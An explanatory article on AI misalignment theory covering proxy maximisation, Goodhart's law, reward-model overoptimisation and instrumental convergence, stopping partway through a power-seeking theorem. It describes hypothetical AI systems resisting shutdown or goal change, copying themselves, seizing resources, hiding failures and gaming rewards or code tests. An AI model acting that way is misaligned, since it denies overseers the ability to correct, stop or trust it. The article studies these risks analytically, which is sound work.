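# Instrumental convergence and proxy maximisation as models of AI misalignment

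## What the terms mean and where the account comes from

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The standard account of how misalignment could end in catastrophe combines two ideas. The first is proxy maximisation, in which a capable system pushes as far as it can towards an objective that only approximates what people want. The second is instrumental convergence, the claim that such a system will find resources, its own survival and power useful as means, whatever its objective. Power here is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Both ideas are older than the AI systems now in use, and both have critics.

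The best-known illustration of the account comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In his example, well-meaning programmers get the goal system of a superintelligence wrong, so that its top goal is to make paperclips. A superintelligence far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, and this one turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It resists with all its might anyone who tries to change its goal.

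The paperclip story assumes that the machine has one goal that governs everything it does, and that being intelligent does not lead it to drop that goal. It also assumes that taking over the planet would help the machine make paperclips, as it would help with many other projects, and that the machine is so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival. The argument does not depend on paperclips, which he chose as an example of something completely arbitrary. A reader can accept some of these assumptions and reject others, so the terms need to be used carefully.

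### Agents, goals and maximisers

In AI research, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) applies the word to people, robots, corporations and thermostats, so calling a system an agent implies very little about it.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For example, hardly anyone values filing a tax return in itself, but Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that filing averts trouble that would interfere with many of the things people do value. According to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), the argument in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) appeals to the possibility of final goals that are overwhelming and stay stable as the system changes. People mostly lack such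 goals. Bostrom had acknowledged in 2003 that a human being, with competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal.

Economists turn goals into numbers with a utility function. Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, defines it as a real-valued function that describes how desirable different outcomes are. An expected-utility maximiser takes each action open to it, multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total:

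EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summing over all outcomes o

Suppose utility U is the number of paperclips. An action that yields 100 paperclips for certain scores 100. A gamble with even odds of 300 paperclips or none scores 150, so the maximiser takes the gamble. If the gamble also destroys a village, it still scores 150, because U counts only paperclips. Much of the worry about maximisers is that they give no weight to anything their utility function leaves out.

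Omohundro's reason for expecting an advanced AI system to resemble this formula is the expected utility theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. An agent whose choices do not fit the pattern of maximising some utility function can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off. He expected a system able to inspect and modify itself to look for such flaws and remove them where the drawbacks were not too great.

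The theorem concerns only the pattern of an agent's choices, so a system can satisfy it without having a utility function written down anywhere inside. Bostrom saw less pressure towards coherence than Omohundro did. A clever bookmaker can exploit an agent with inconsistent beliefs, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or has a policy of never betting, loses little by staying inconsistent and saves some effort.

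### How a system comes to have the wrong goal

A proxy objective is a measurable or learned stand-in for what people want. In a simple example from Omohundro, a chess-playing robot keeps an internal register of the games it has won. If its utility function rewards a large number in the register, some part of the program can raise the number directly, and the robot no longer needs to play chess. The register was a fair proxy for winning until the robot could raise the number without winning games.

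Proxy failure occurs when raising a proxy leads to less of what people want. An imperfect proxy may do no harm for years if nobody tries to raise it. The tendency for harm to begin when people do try is called Goodhart's law.

Researchers usually trace wrong goals to two sources, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with experiments. One source is goal misspecification, which occurs when the goal that a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for what they want. In one experiment, researchers trained AI systems with feedback from human evaluators. The evaluators wanted correct answers, but the training rewarded answers they approved of. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

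Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that sat in the same place in every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had required the same behaviour during training, so the trainers could not have told from the agent's record which of the two it had learned.

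The two sources need different fixes. More careful evaluators might have helped in the first experiment. In the second, the trainers had asked for the right thing but needed more varied levels. The difference matters less for the standard account, because the system pursues a proxy in both cases.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary" in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis answers an objection many people raise when they hear the paperclip story, that a machine clever enough to dismantle the planet would be clever enough to see that paperclips are not worth it.

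Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper about the orthogonality thesis, treats the word as too loaded and suggests "efficiency" instead. Bostrom borrows a test case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because even if it is irrational, the man could still be superb at planning and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

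The thesis draws some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts will not by itself give a machine better goals. But the thesis does not depend on his view. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan brilliantly yet lack the ability to grasp them.

If the thesis is true, a system can get better at achieving a wrong goal without the goal itself improving. The standard account depends on this because otherwise systems would lose their bad goals as they became more intelligent, and the most powerful ones would be the safest.

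The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom allows small exceptions. For example, a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. Nor does the thesis show that bad goals are likely. The account needs a separate argument for that, about how systems get their goals. Bostrom only sketches one, which is that a machine that values only calculating the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. This was a reasonable guess in 2012, but it is much less clear how it applies to systems that learn from enormous quantities of human writing and from human ratings.

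### From Wiener to Russell

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), set out the first half of the account. Wiener discussed draughts programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He then imagined a similar machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. It would have to learn from war games because nobody could train it on real wars. If the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also described a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before he learned that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really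 desire".

The machine in that warning is dangerous because it acts so fast that the damage is done before its operators understand what it is doing. It does not resist them. Wiener also had another worry, which he explained by comparison with slavery. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but the two qualities conflict. A clever Greek slave must often have run the life of his duller Roman master, and he could have done so without misunderstanding an order.

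Bostrom's 2003 paper describes resistance to goal change and gives a reason for it. If an agent's top goal is X, and it expects that coming to want Y would make X less likely, it has no reason to let itself be changed. Bostrom found this reassuring because it meant that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would stay friendly, but the same reasoning keeps the paperclip machine making paperclips. He limited the argument to systems with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and he thought this was a good reason to build systems that way.

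Right after the paperclip example, Bostrom mentions a second, subtler failure. A superintelligence might bring about a state of affairs that people today would judge desirable but that is really a "false utopia", in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. This scenario has received far less attention than the famous paperclips. It is unclear whether the two are the same kind of failure, because people might well have approved of the false utopia in advance, whereas nobody in the paperclip story would have approved of the outcome.

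Omohundro then argued that almost any goal would lead a machine to behave dangerously. In a 2008 talk, he used the seemingly harmless example of a chess robot. He predicted that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would resist being turned off because it could then play no more chess. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls these behaviours "drives" and defines them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He was describing what happens by default, and he thought that careful design could change it.

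Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. It complements the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. Shared instrumental goals would make its behaviour partly predictable even to someone who didn't know its final goal. *Superintelligence* developed both theses at book length in 2014.

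In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell blames the way engineers build AI. Under what he calls the standard model, people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This model is a method of design, whereas the standard account is a prediction about where such methods lead. As Russell later summarised it, catastrophe needs only a highly competent machine and people who are imperfect at specifying what they want. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* bases a replacement model on the premise that people cannot necessarily articulate their own values and needs, so the machine has to respond to them "whatever they are". Russell's lecture slides give the new model's three principles: the machine's goal is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its evidence about them. A machine built this way should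 ask permission and let people switch it off, since it may have misjudged what they want.

### What a system could align with

Russell's principles are stated in terms of preferences. Philosophers who work on alignment distinguish preferences from other answers to the question of what an AI system should follow.

The crudest form of alignment is with instructions, where the system does what its user literally tells it to do. The next is with intentions, where it does what the user meant. Russell illustrates the gap in the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* podcast interview. Someone who asks for coffee would like coffee on the whole, but does not want anyone killed for it, or a bank account emptied, or a 300-mile walk across a desert.

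If a smoker asks an assistant to order cigarettes, it can easily satisfy both his instruction and his intention. His revealed preferences, the ones his behaviour shows, also favour cigarettes, so a system that learned from his purchases would keep ordering them. But behaviour is poor evidence of what someone has reason to want, because people choose things that harm them through ignorance or addiction, and those who have had very little often learn not to want more. One remedy is to ask what he would prefer if he knew the facts and reasoned well, though even then he might prefer to smoke.

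His interests are what is good for him, such as health, friendships, security and some independence, whether or not he wants these things. Values are broader. They concern what ought to be done, so they also cover his children, who breathe the smoke, and fairness to people he will never meet.

Endorsed interests lie between informed preferences and interests. They are what a person would accept as good for them after informed reflection, which may differ from what they ask for or choose in the moment. Quitting is among the smoker's endorsed interests if he would accept on reflection that it is good for him, even while he is asking for a packet. But if he would conclude, knowing the facts, that the pleasure is worth the risk, then quitting is not an endorsed interest, even if his doctor disagrees. A related idea appears earlier in Bostrom's 2003 paper, which suggested asking a superintelligence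 to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and better minds. Any real system would also have to estimate what a person would conclude, because nobody can observe the result of reflection that has not happened.

An interest-tracking system is an AI system whose actions follow its user's endorsed interests and change when those interests change. A system with a perfect copy of the user's interests as of this morning would behave the same way today, but its actions would stop matching her interests as she changed her mind. An interest-tracking system is very different from the paperclip machine in this respect because it has no fixed objective to defend against her.

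### The positions in dispute

Defenders of the standard account hold that a capable enough system with a wrong objective will maximise it, seek power as a means of doing so, and cause a catastrophe unless someone prevents it. Some critics agree that the same means are useful for very different goals but doubt that this leads to catastrophe, because a system's reason to seek power may be outweighed, or the system may have no opportunity to act on it. Others argue that the AI systems people actually train may not maximise anything. A further claim is that an interest-tracking system could get its user's endorsed interests right and still fail her by eroding her agency or leaving her under domination. Agency is her capacity to form goals, choose among real options and act on the choice. Domination is subjection to another's unchecked capacity to interfere with her, even if that capacity is never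 used. The reply is that anyone who reflected properly would count agency and freedom from domination among her own interests, so a system that deprived her of either was following a proxy after all.

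## The case that maximising a proxy ends badly

Schools use test scores as a proxy for education and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare, usually without disastrous results. A proxy can leave things out and still be useful, so the standard account needs an argument that maximising one ends badly. The best-known mathematical argument, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), is that the things people care about compete for the same limited resources, so a system that pursues only some of them will take resources from the rest.

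### A model with limited resources

In the model, a person can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute she cares about. Her utility U rises with each attribute. The constraint C ≤ 0 limits what is possible, and C also rises with each attribute, so once C reaches zero, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

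She cannot list everything she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The proxy is correct about the attributes it includes, because it rises with each of them. The robot then changes the world until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. The model includes no assumptions about how the robot does this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, the designers'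 utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing happens whichever two attributes they pick.

The fall occurs because, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level there. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the robot would not yet have settled.

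The main theorem gives conditions under which the lowest possible level is terrible. Suppose that for every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and give at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Then for any u, and any attribute k that a proxy omits, there is a threshold B. If k can fall below B, maximising that proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower and keeps it there. Since u can be any number, the possible loss has no limit. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, the robot can maximise some incomplete proxy without such a loss.

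Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the extra utility per unit of resources used to increase attribute i. The condition holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero. This assumes that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resources needed per unit of increase in an attribute never approach zero.

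### An example with two goods

Suppose someone cares about two goods, x and y, and her true value is ln x + ln y. The goods share a limit, x + y ≤ 10. She starts with one unit of x and five of y, and her assistant maximises x alone.

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |

At the start she is using only six of the ten units, so the assistant can raise x to 5 without reducing y, and the proxy and her true value rise together. After that all ten units are in use, and each further unit of x means one less unit of y.

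With logarithms, a little more of a good is worth, per unit, 1 divided by the amount she already has. At (5, 5), trading a little y for the same amount of x gains as much value as it loses. At (9, 1), the x she gains is worth only a ninth as much as the y she gives up, and at (9.9, 0.1) only a ninety-ninth as much. Her value falls without limit as y approaches zero, while the proxy rises towards 10.

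The early rise would happen even without spare resources. If she had started at (1, 9), gaining each unit of x would have meant giving up a unit of y from the outset, but her value would still have risen from 2.20 to 3.22 as she moved to (5, 5), because she was short of x. In both cases, someone who judged the assistant by its early results would conclude that x was a good proxy.

Leaving y out does not by itself cause the harm. If her true value were x + y, the assistant would finish at (10, 0) with a total of 10, the most she could have had.

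### When a proxy helps

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the model but argues that the theorem identifies the wrong conditions. It shows only that things would go badly if an omitted attribute could fall far enough. If y cannot fall below 1 in the example, perhaps because the law guarantees her that much, the assistant stops at (9, 1) and she ends up with 2.20, better than the 1.61 she started with. She is better off as long as y cannot fall below about 0.53. A reviewer's summary on NeurIPS's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) similarly reduces the result to the claim that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

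Neth also thinks that compactness excludes too much. It rules out every utility function with a lower limit, although proxy failure can surely happen with such functions too. In his example, true utility always lies between 0 and 1. Maximising it leads to an even balance of two goods, while maximising one good as a proxy still drives the other to its minimum.

He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. In that case, maximising the proxy will miss the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. In that case, a system that keeps maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done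 nothing.

In the two-good example, Actual Balance holds if y can fall to 0.1 and fails if y cannot fall below 1. Neth's own example is a university department that counts publications. It may do better for a while by publishing more papers, each slightly less significant. But if it lets significance fall to nothing, no number of papers will make up for it.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it includes the claim that losing the omitted attribute would outweigh any gain. But it makes clear that judging a particular proxy requires knowing what it leaves out, how far those things could fall, and whether gains elsewhere could compensate. The answers are obvious for the paperclip machine. For an ordinary business target, laws and customers' ability to leave may stop the omitted things from falling very far.

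Neth also distinguishes falling short of the best possible outcome from ending up worse off than at present. If y cannot fall below 1, using the proxy leaves the user 1.02 below the best outcome but 0.59 above where she began. Measuring her true value would be worthwhile only if doing so reduced that value by less than 1.02.

All these results are about the long run. They don't show how soon the harm begins without further assumptions about how the system optimises. Something else may interrupt the system before then, though Neth thinks it would be unwise to count on that.

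### Goodhart's law and its kinds

Goodhart's law is the warning that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail like this. An employer who hires by test score could run into all four.

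Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A score reflects both ability and luck, so the top scorer out of a thousand applicants was probably lucky as well as able, and her ability is probably lower than her score suggests. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Applicants with higher scores may generally do better work, but the few with perfect scores may have done little for years except practise tests.

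Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that has no effect on the goal. For example, training employees in test technique raises their scores without making them better at the job. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people exploit the proxy for their own purposes. For example, applicants might buy the answers to the test.

The kinds of Goodhart effect differ in how much harm they do. Regressional Goodhart alone gives the employer no reason to stop using the test, because the top scorer is still a better choice than someone picked at random. The two-good example is a case of extremal Goodhart, since true value rises with x up to (5, 5) and then falls as x keeps rising. The case for catastrophe needs something like extremal Goodhart, because a proxy that is merely noisy would disappoint people without making them worse off.

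### Reward-model overoptimisation

Developers who train language models on human judgement use a proxy for it, because people are too slow to rate every answer. They collect a sample of people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Earlier experiments had shown that a flawed reward can become more dangerous as agents improve. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan et al. (2021) trained agents of varying capability on misspecified rewards. More capable agents typically got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

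Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the same problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on data labelled by the large one, then optimised a language model against a small one. The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell.

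In one method, the researchers generated many answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest. The true score then roughly followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the language model's output has moved from where it started (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

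These were 2022 models with a simulated judge, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) reduced it by scoring answers with several reward models, although Neth points out that a set of proxies can still all leave out the same thing. Recent models also exploit flaws in the tests that score their code.

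In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa and colleagues worked out when the gains from training should disappear. They treated a reward model's score as the true value of an answer plus an independent error. If very large errors are rare enough, harder optimisation keeps improving the true value. If they are more common, a language model can reach an enormous score while being no better than it was before training. The reward models they examined seemed to fall into the first, safer case. Even in the second case, the user loses only the benefit of training, whereas the loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is unlimited.

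### How good a proxy has to be

Omitting something important from a proxy is a crude mistake that developers might hope to avoid. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study subtler errors in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They suppose that researchers can guarantee, before deployment, that an agent's values are close to human values, and work out whether a catastrophic proxy could still be close enough to pass. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives human value to the lowest level possible, whatever method of optimisation the agent uses.

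Suppose a world has a finite number of states, and researchers can guarantee that an agent misjudges at most a certain share of them. If people regard no state as perfect and the guarantee allows even one mistake, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy it. For example, two trains are approaching a junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash if it optimises hard enough.

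In a continuous world with bounded values, no guarantee of this kind is strict enough, however small the error it allows, because a proxy can always match human values almost everywhere and still have a thin spike of value at the worst possible state.

A third result concerns an agent that cares about everything people care about but weighs it differently. In the two-good example, an assistant that maximises 99 ln x + ln y ends up at (9.9, 0.1), which is as bad as if it had left y out and stopped at the same point. But that takes a huge error in the weights. An assistant that maximises 2 ln x + ln y ends up at about (6.7, 3.3), where her true value is 3.10, compared with a best possible 3.22.

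Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They say that the spike is not a natural construction, and they expect that with a strong guarantee most natural proxies would be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy, which the model does not include.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a safe proxy is very hard to specify. Their argument covers objectives that score only outcomes, not those that score actions directly, for example by how closely the actions match what a person would do.

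Marklund and colleagues begin with two robots that have no information about what people want. One behaves at random, so it probably just falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random objective, which makes the world unrecognisable. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two, so the danger in their model comes from competence.

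Their theorem puts a minimum on how much information about people's true objective the proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

Here p measures how likely a capable agent is to be able to bring about a particular outcome if it tried. This chance is averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the average for the outcome where it is highest. D measures the gap between the threshold and what maximising a random objective would achieve. The formula divides by p because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer needs to list enough alternatives to include one that the agent can reach.

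The minimum can be much smaller than the list the researchers suppose for a coding agent, which might contain millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes to describe. If the threshold is 0.5, a random objective achieves about 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The minimum becomes prohibitive only if a random objective does astronomically badly or particular outcomes are much harder to reach.

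The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who knows that a blackout in Leeds would be bad can infer the same about Bradford. The researchers extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and they argue that the minimum may barely change. But this version still assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another. These assumptions make the theorem weak evidence about systems that learn from large amounts of human writing, although the paper's conclusion is meant to cover any objective that current industrial methods produce.

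*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same three researchers, describes how ordinary training could produce a bad proxy. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

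The mathematical example has three states. An agent waits in a common state, which is worth 0, until it gets a chance to move on. It then passes through an intermediate state, which is worth −1, and reaches the goal, which is worth a large amount, before returning to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Each round then takes an average of 102 steps and has a total value of 19, or about 0.19 a step.

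Now suppose the proxy mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. The agent can stay there and collect 1 every step, whereas going round repeatedly would earn only about 0.21 proxy reward a step. It therefore stays, and the person loses 1 every step, the worst possible result in this example. The mistake does so much damage because the agent can reach the goal only occasionally but can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

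A common way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this mistake. The method assumes that people choose between short stretches of behaviour only by the rewards within them, but people also consider where each stretch leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and the data is unlimited, the learned reward for a state equals the reward people expect to follow from it, up to a constant.

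In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues cite an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then builds up to longer periods. If the proxy rewards the short successes, the therapist could get more reward by never moving on to longer periods, because a cured patient stops coming.

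This route to a bad proxy is more realistic than the spike, because the error comes from a common training method. But the proof that a slight error leads to the worst result covers only the three-state example. The researchers leave a general theorem to future work and admit their exact definition of the error is probably too strict for real cases. They also expect a well-meaning company to notice and fix the therapist's behaviour, though the company might then find that the system had settled on some other intermediate goal.

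### Stopping in time

If optimising a proxy helps at first and harms later, an obvious remedy is to stop in between. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports this with a theorem called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some proxy optimised to a limited degree does better than uninformed behaviour, however little information the designer can convey. Cross and colleagues suggest systems called quantilisers, which pick an action from among the best few per cent instead of always taking the best. Both approaches give up some of what a more capable system could achieve.

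As another remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose forbidding the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. In the two-good example, a robot that had to leave y at 5 would stop at (5, 5). But a designer who cannot list what she cares about also cannot easily tell the robot what to leave alone.

The person could also change the proxy as the robot acts. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. If it never wastes any, she can raise her utility for a while by keeping the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy and updating the list as sensitivities change. This works only if the robot moves slowly enough for her to react and does not stop her from changing its objective. Under some further assumptions, combining these updates with the ban on side effects leads to the best possible state.

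Neth objects that the plan requires her to measure the things she needed a proxy for. He suggests instead that she maximise the best proxy she can think of, stop if things seem to be getting worse, and try another. She then has to know only whether her true value is going up or down, though even that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or something else is changing at the same time. She also has to be able to switch the system off.

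### Getting what can be measured

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how people could gradually lose the ability to notice when proxies fail. He argues that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. In his scenario, society gets much better at achieving measurable goals as AI improves, while its ability to achieve goals that are harder to measure lags behind.

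For a while the results are good, and people correct the problems they notice. Police forces that use AI to reduce complaints may make the streets safer at first. Later, the easiest way to reduce complaints may be to hide failures and give people a false sense of security. Voters and regulators can respond with better measures and new rules. But as the systems become more complicated, people also need AI's help to find and correct the failures, and they have to judge that help by measurable results. Even their approval of how things are going may become another proxy. A country that slowed down could fall behind the others, so each has a reason to continue.

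This could happen with many systems, each pursuing a modest target that people revise from time to time, whereas the paperclip story requires a single superintelligence with one fixed goal. People could lose control gradually rather than on a particular day. But proxies would have to fail faster than people can detect the failures, and Christiano argues for this only informally, without a model or a measurement. AI could also make some hard things easier to measure, for example by comparing crime reports with hospital records, and it is unclear whether proxy failure or better measurement would have the stronger effect.

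## The case that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

A system that maximises a bad proxy can do only limited damage if people can stop it in time. Most remedies for proxy failure depend on people being able to intervene, whether by switching the system off, correcting its objective, or keeping part of the world out of its reach. The standard account expects a capable system to obstruct these interventions because of instrumental convergence.

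### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

Omohundro argued for each drive separately. Bostrom's 2012 paper turned the idea into a list of five instrumental goals that are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents": survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology, and more resources. The word "situated" matters because the usefulness of each goal depends on the agent's circumstances, and Bostrom discusses exceptions.

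Survival is the simplest case, since the chess robot cannot play chess once it is switched off. Omohundro expected such a system to make copies of itself and keep them far apart, so that no single accident could destroy them all. Bostrom points out that software able to copy itself may have no reason to protect a particular copy if another copy with the same goal will carry on playing.

Bostrom considers preserving one's goals a more basic aim than survival. In an example from Omohundro, an agent that loves books has a strong reason to stop an arsonist from changing its utility function. It would have the same reason to stop a well-meaning engineer who thought it had too many books.

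Omohundro mentions exceptions, in which a system would want to modify its own utility function. For example, a system with very little memory might simplify its utility function to save space, and a system under threat might make itself value revenge so that rivals who could inspect it would leave it alone. Bostrom adds that an agent may gain by adopting goals that others like, if they can read its goals and will cooperate only with agents they trust. An AI system would be in that position if its developers could read its goals, but they cannot yet do this reliably.

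Better cognition makes an agent better at predicting and planning, and so more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is. But improving cognition takes resources, and an agent that can consult a reliable expert may not need the expertise itself. Bostrom thought the incentive to improve cognition would be strongest for an agent with open-ended goals that had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. Better technology is also useful because it lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs, though an agent might reasonably skip an invention that would take more effort to develop than it would ever save.

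Much of the worry is about the last item on the list, resources. All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy, so Omohundro expected systems to acquire more of these and waste less. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It might turn the whole planet into computers to help.

Even a modest goal can give a machine a reason to seek resources. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be quite certain that it counted them correctly, so it could go on using resources to check. This is a problem only if the machine tries to make its chance of success as high as possible and gives no weight to the resources it uses. A machine that stopped when it was 99 per cent sure would not need vast resources.

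Most of the items on Bostrom's list widen the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Later writers call this shared feature "power", which Bostrom does not list as a separate item.

### A theorem about optimal agents

These arguments are informal, and some AI researchers objected that they attribute human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues answered in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021) with a theorem that depends only on the structure of an agent's options.

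Their setting is the Markov decision process, a simplified world that changes in steps. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states and the agent picks an action. The chance of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields the most reward possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now.

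Turner and colleagues' method is roughly like analysing a board game, with positions as the states. They keep the rules fixed, vary what counts as winning, and look for moves that are good under most definitions of winning.

They define the power of a state as the average value an agent could attain from there, over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and E means the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and cannot affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

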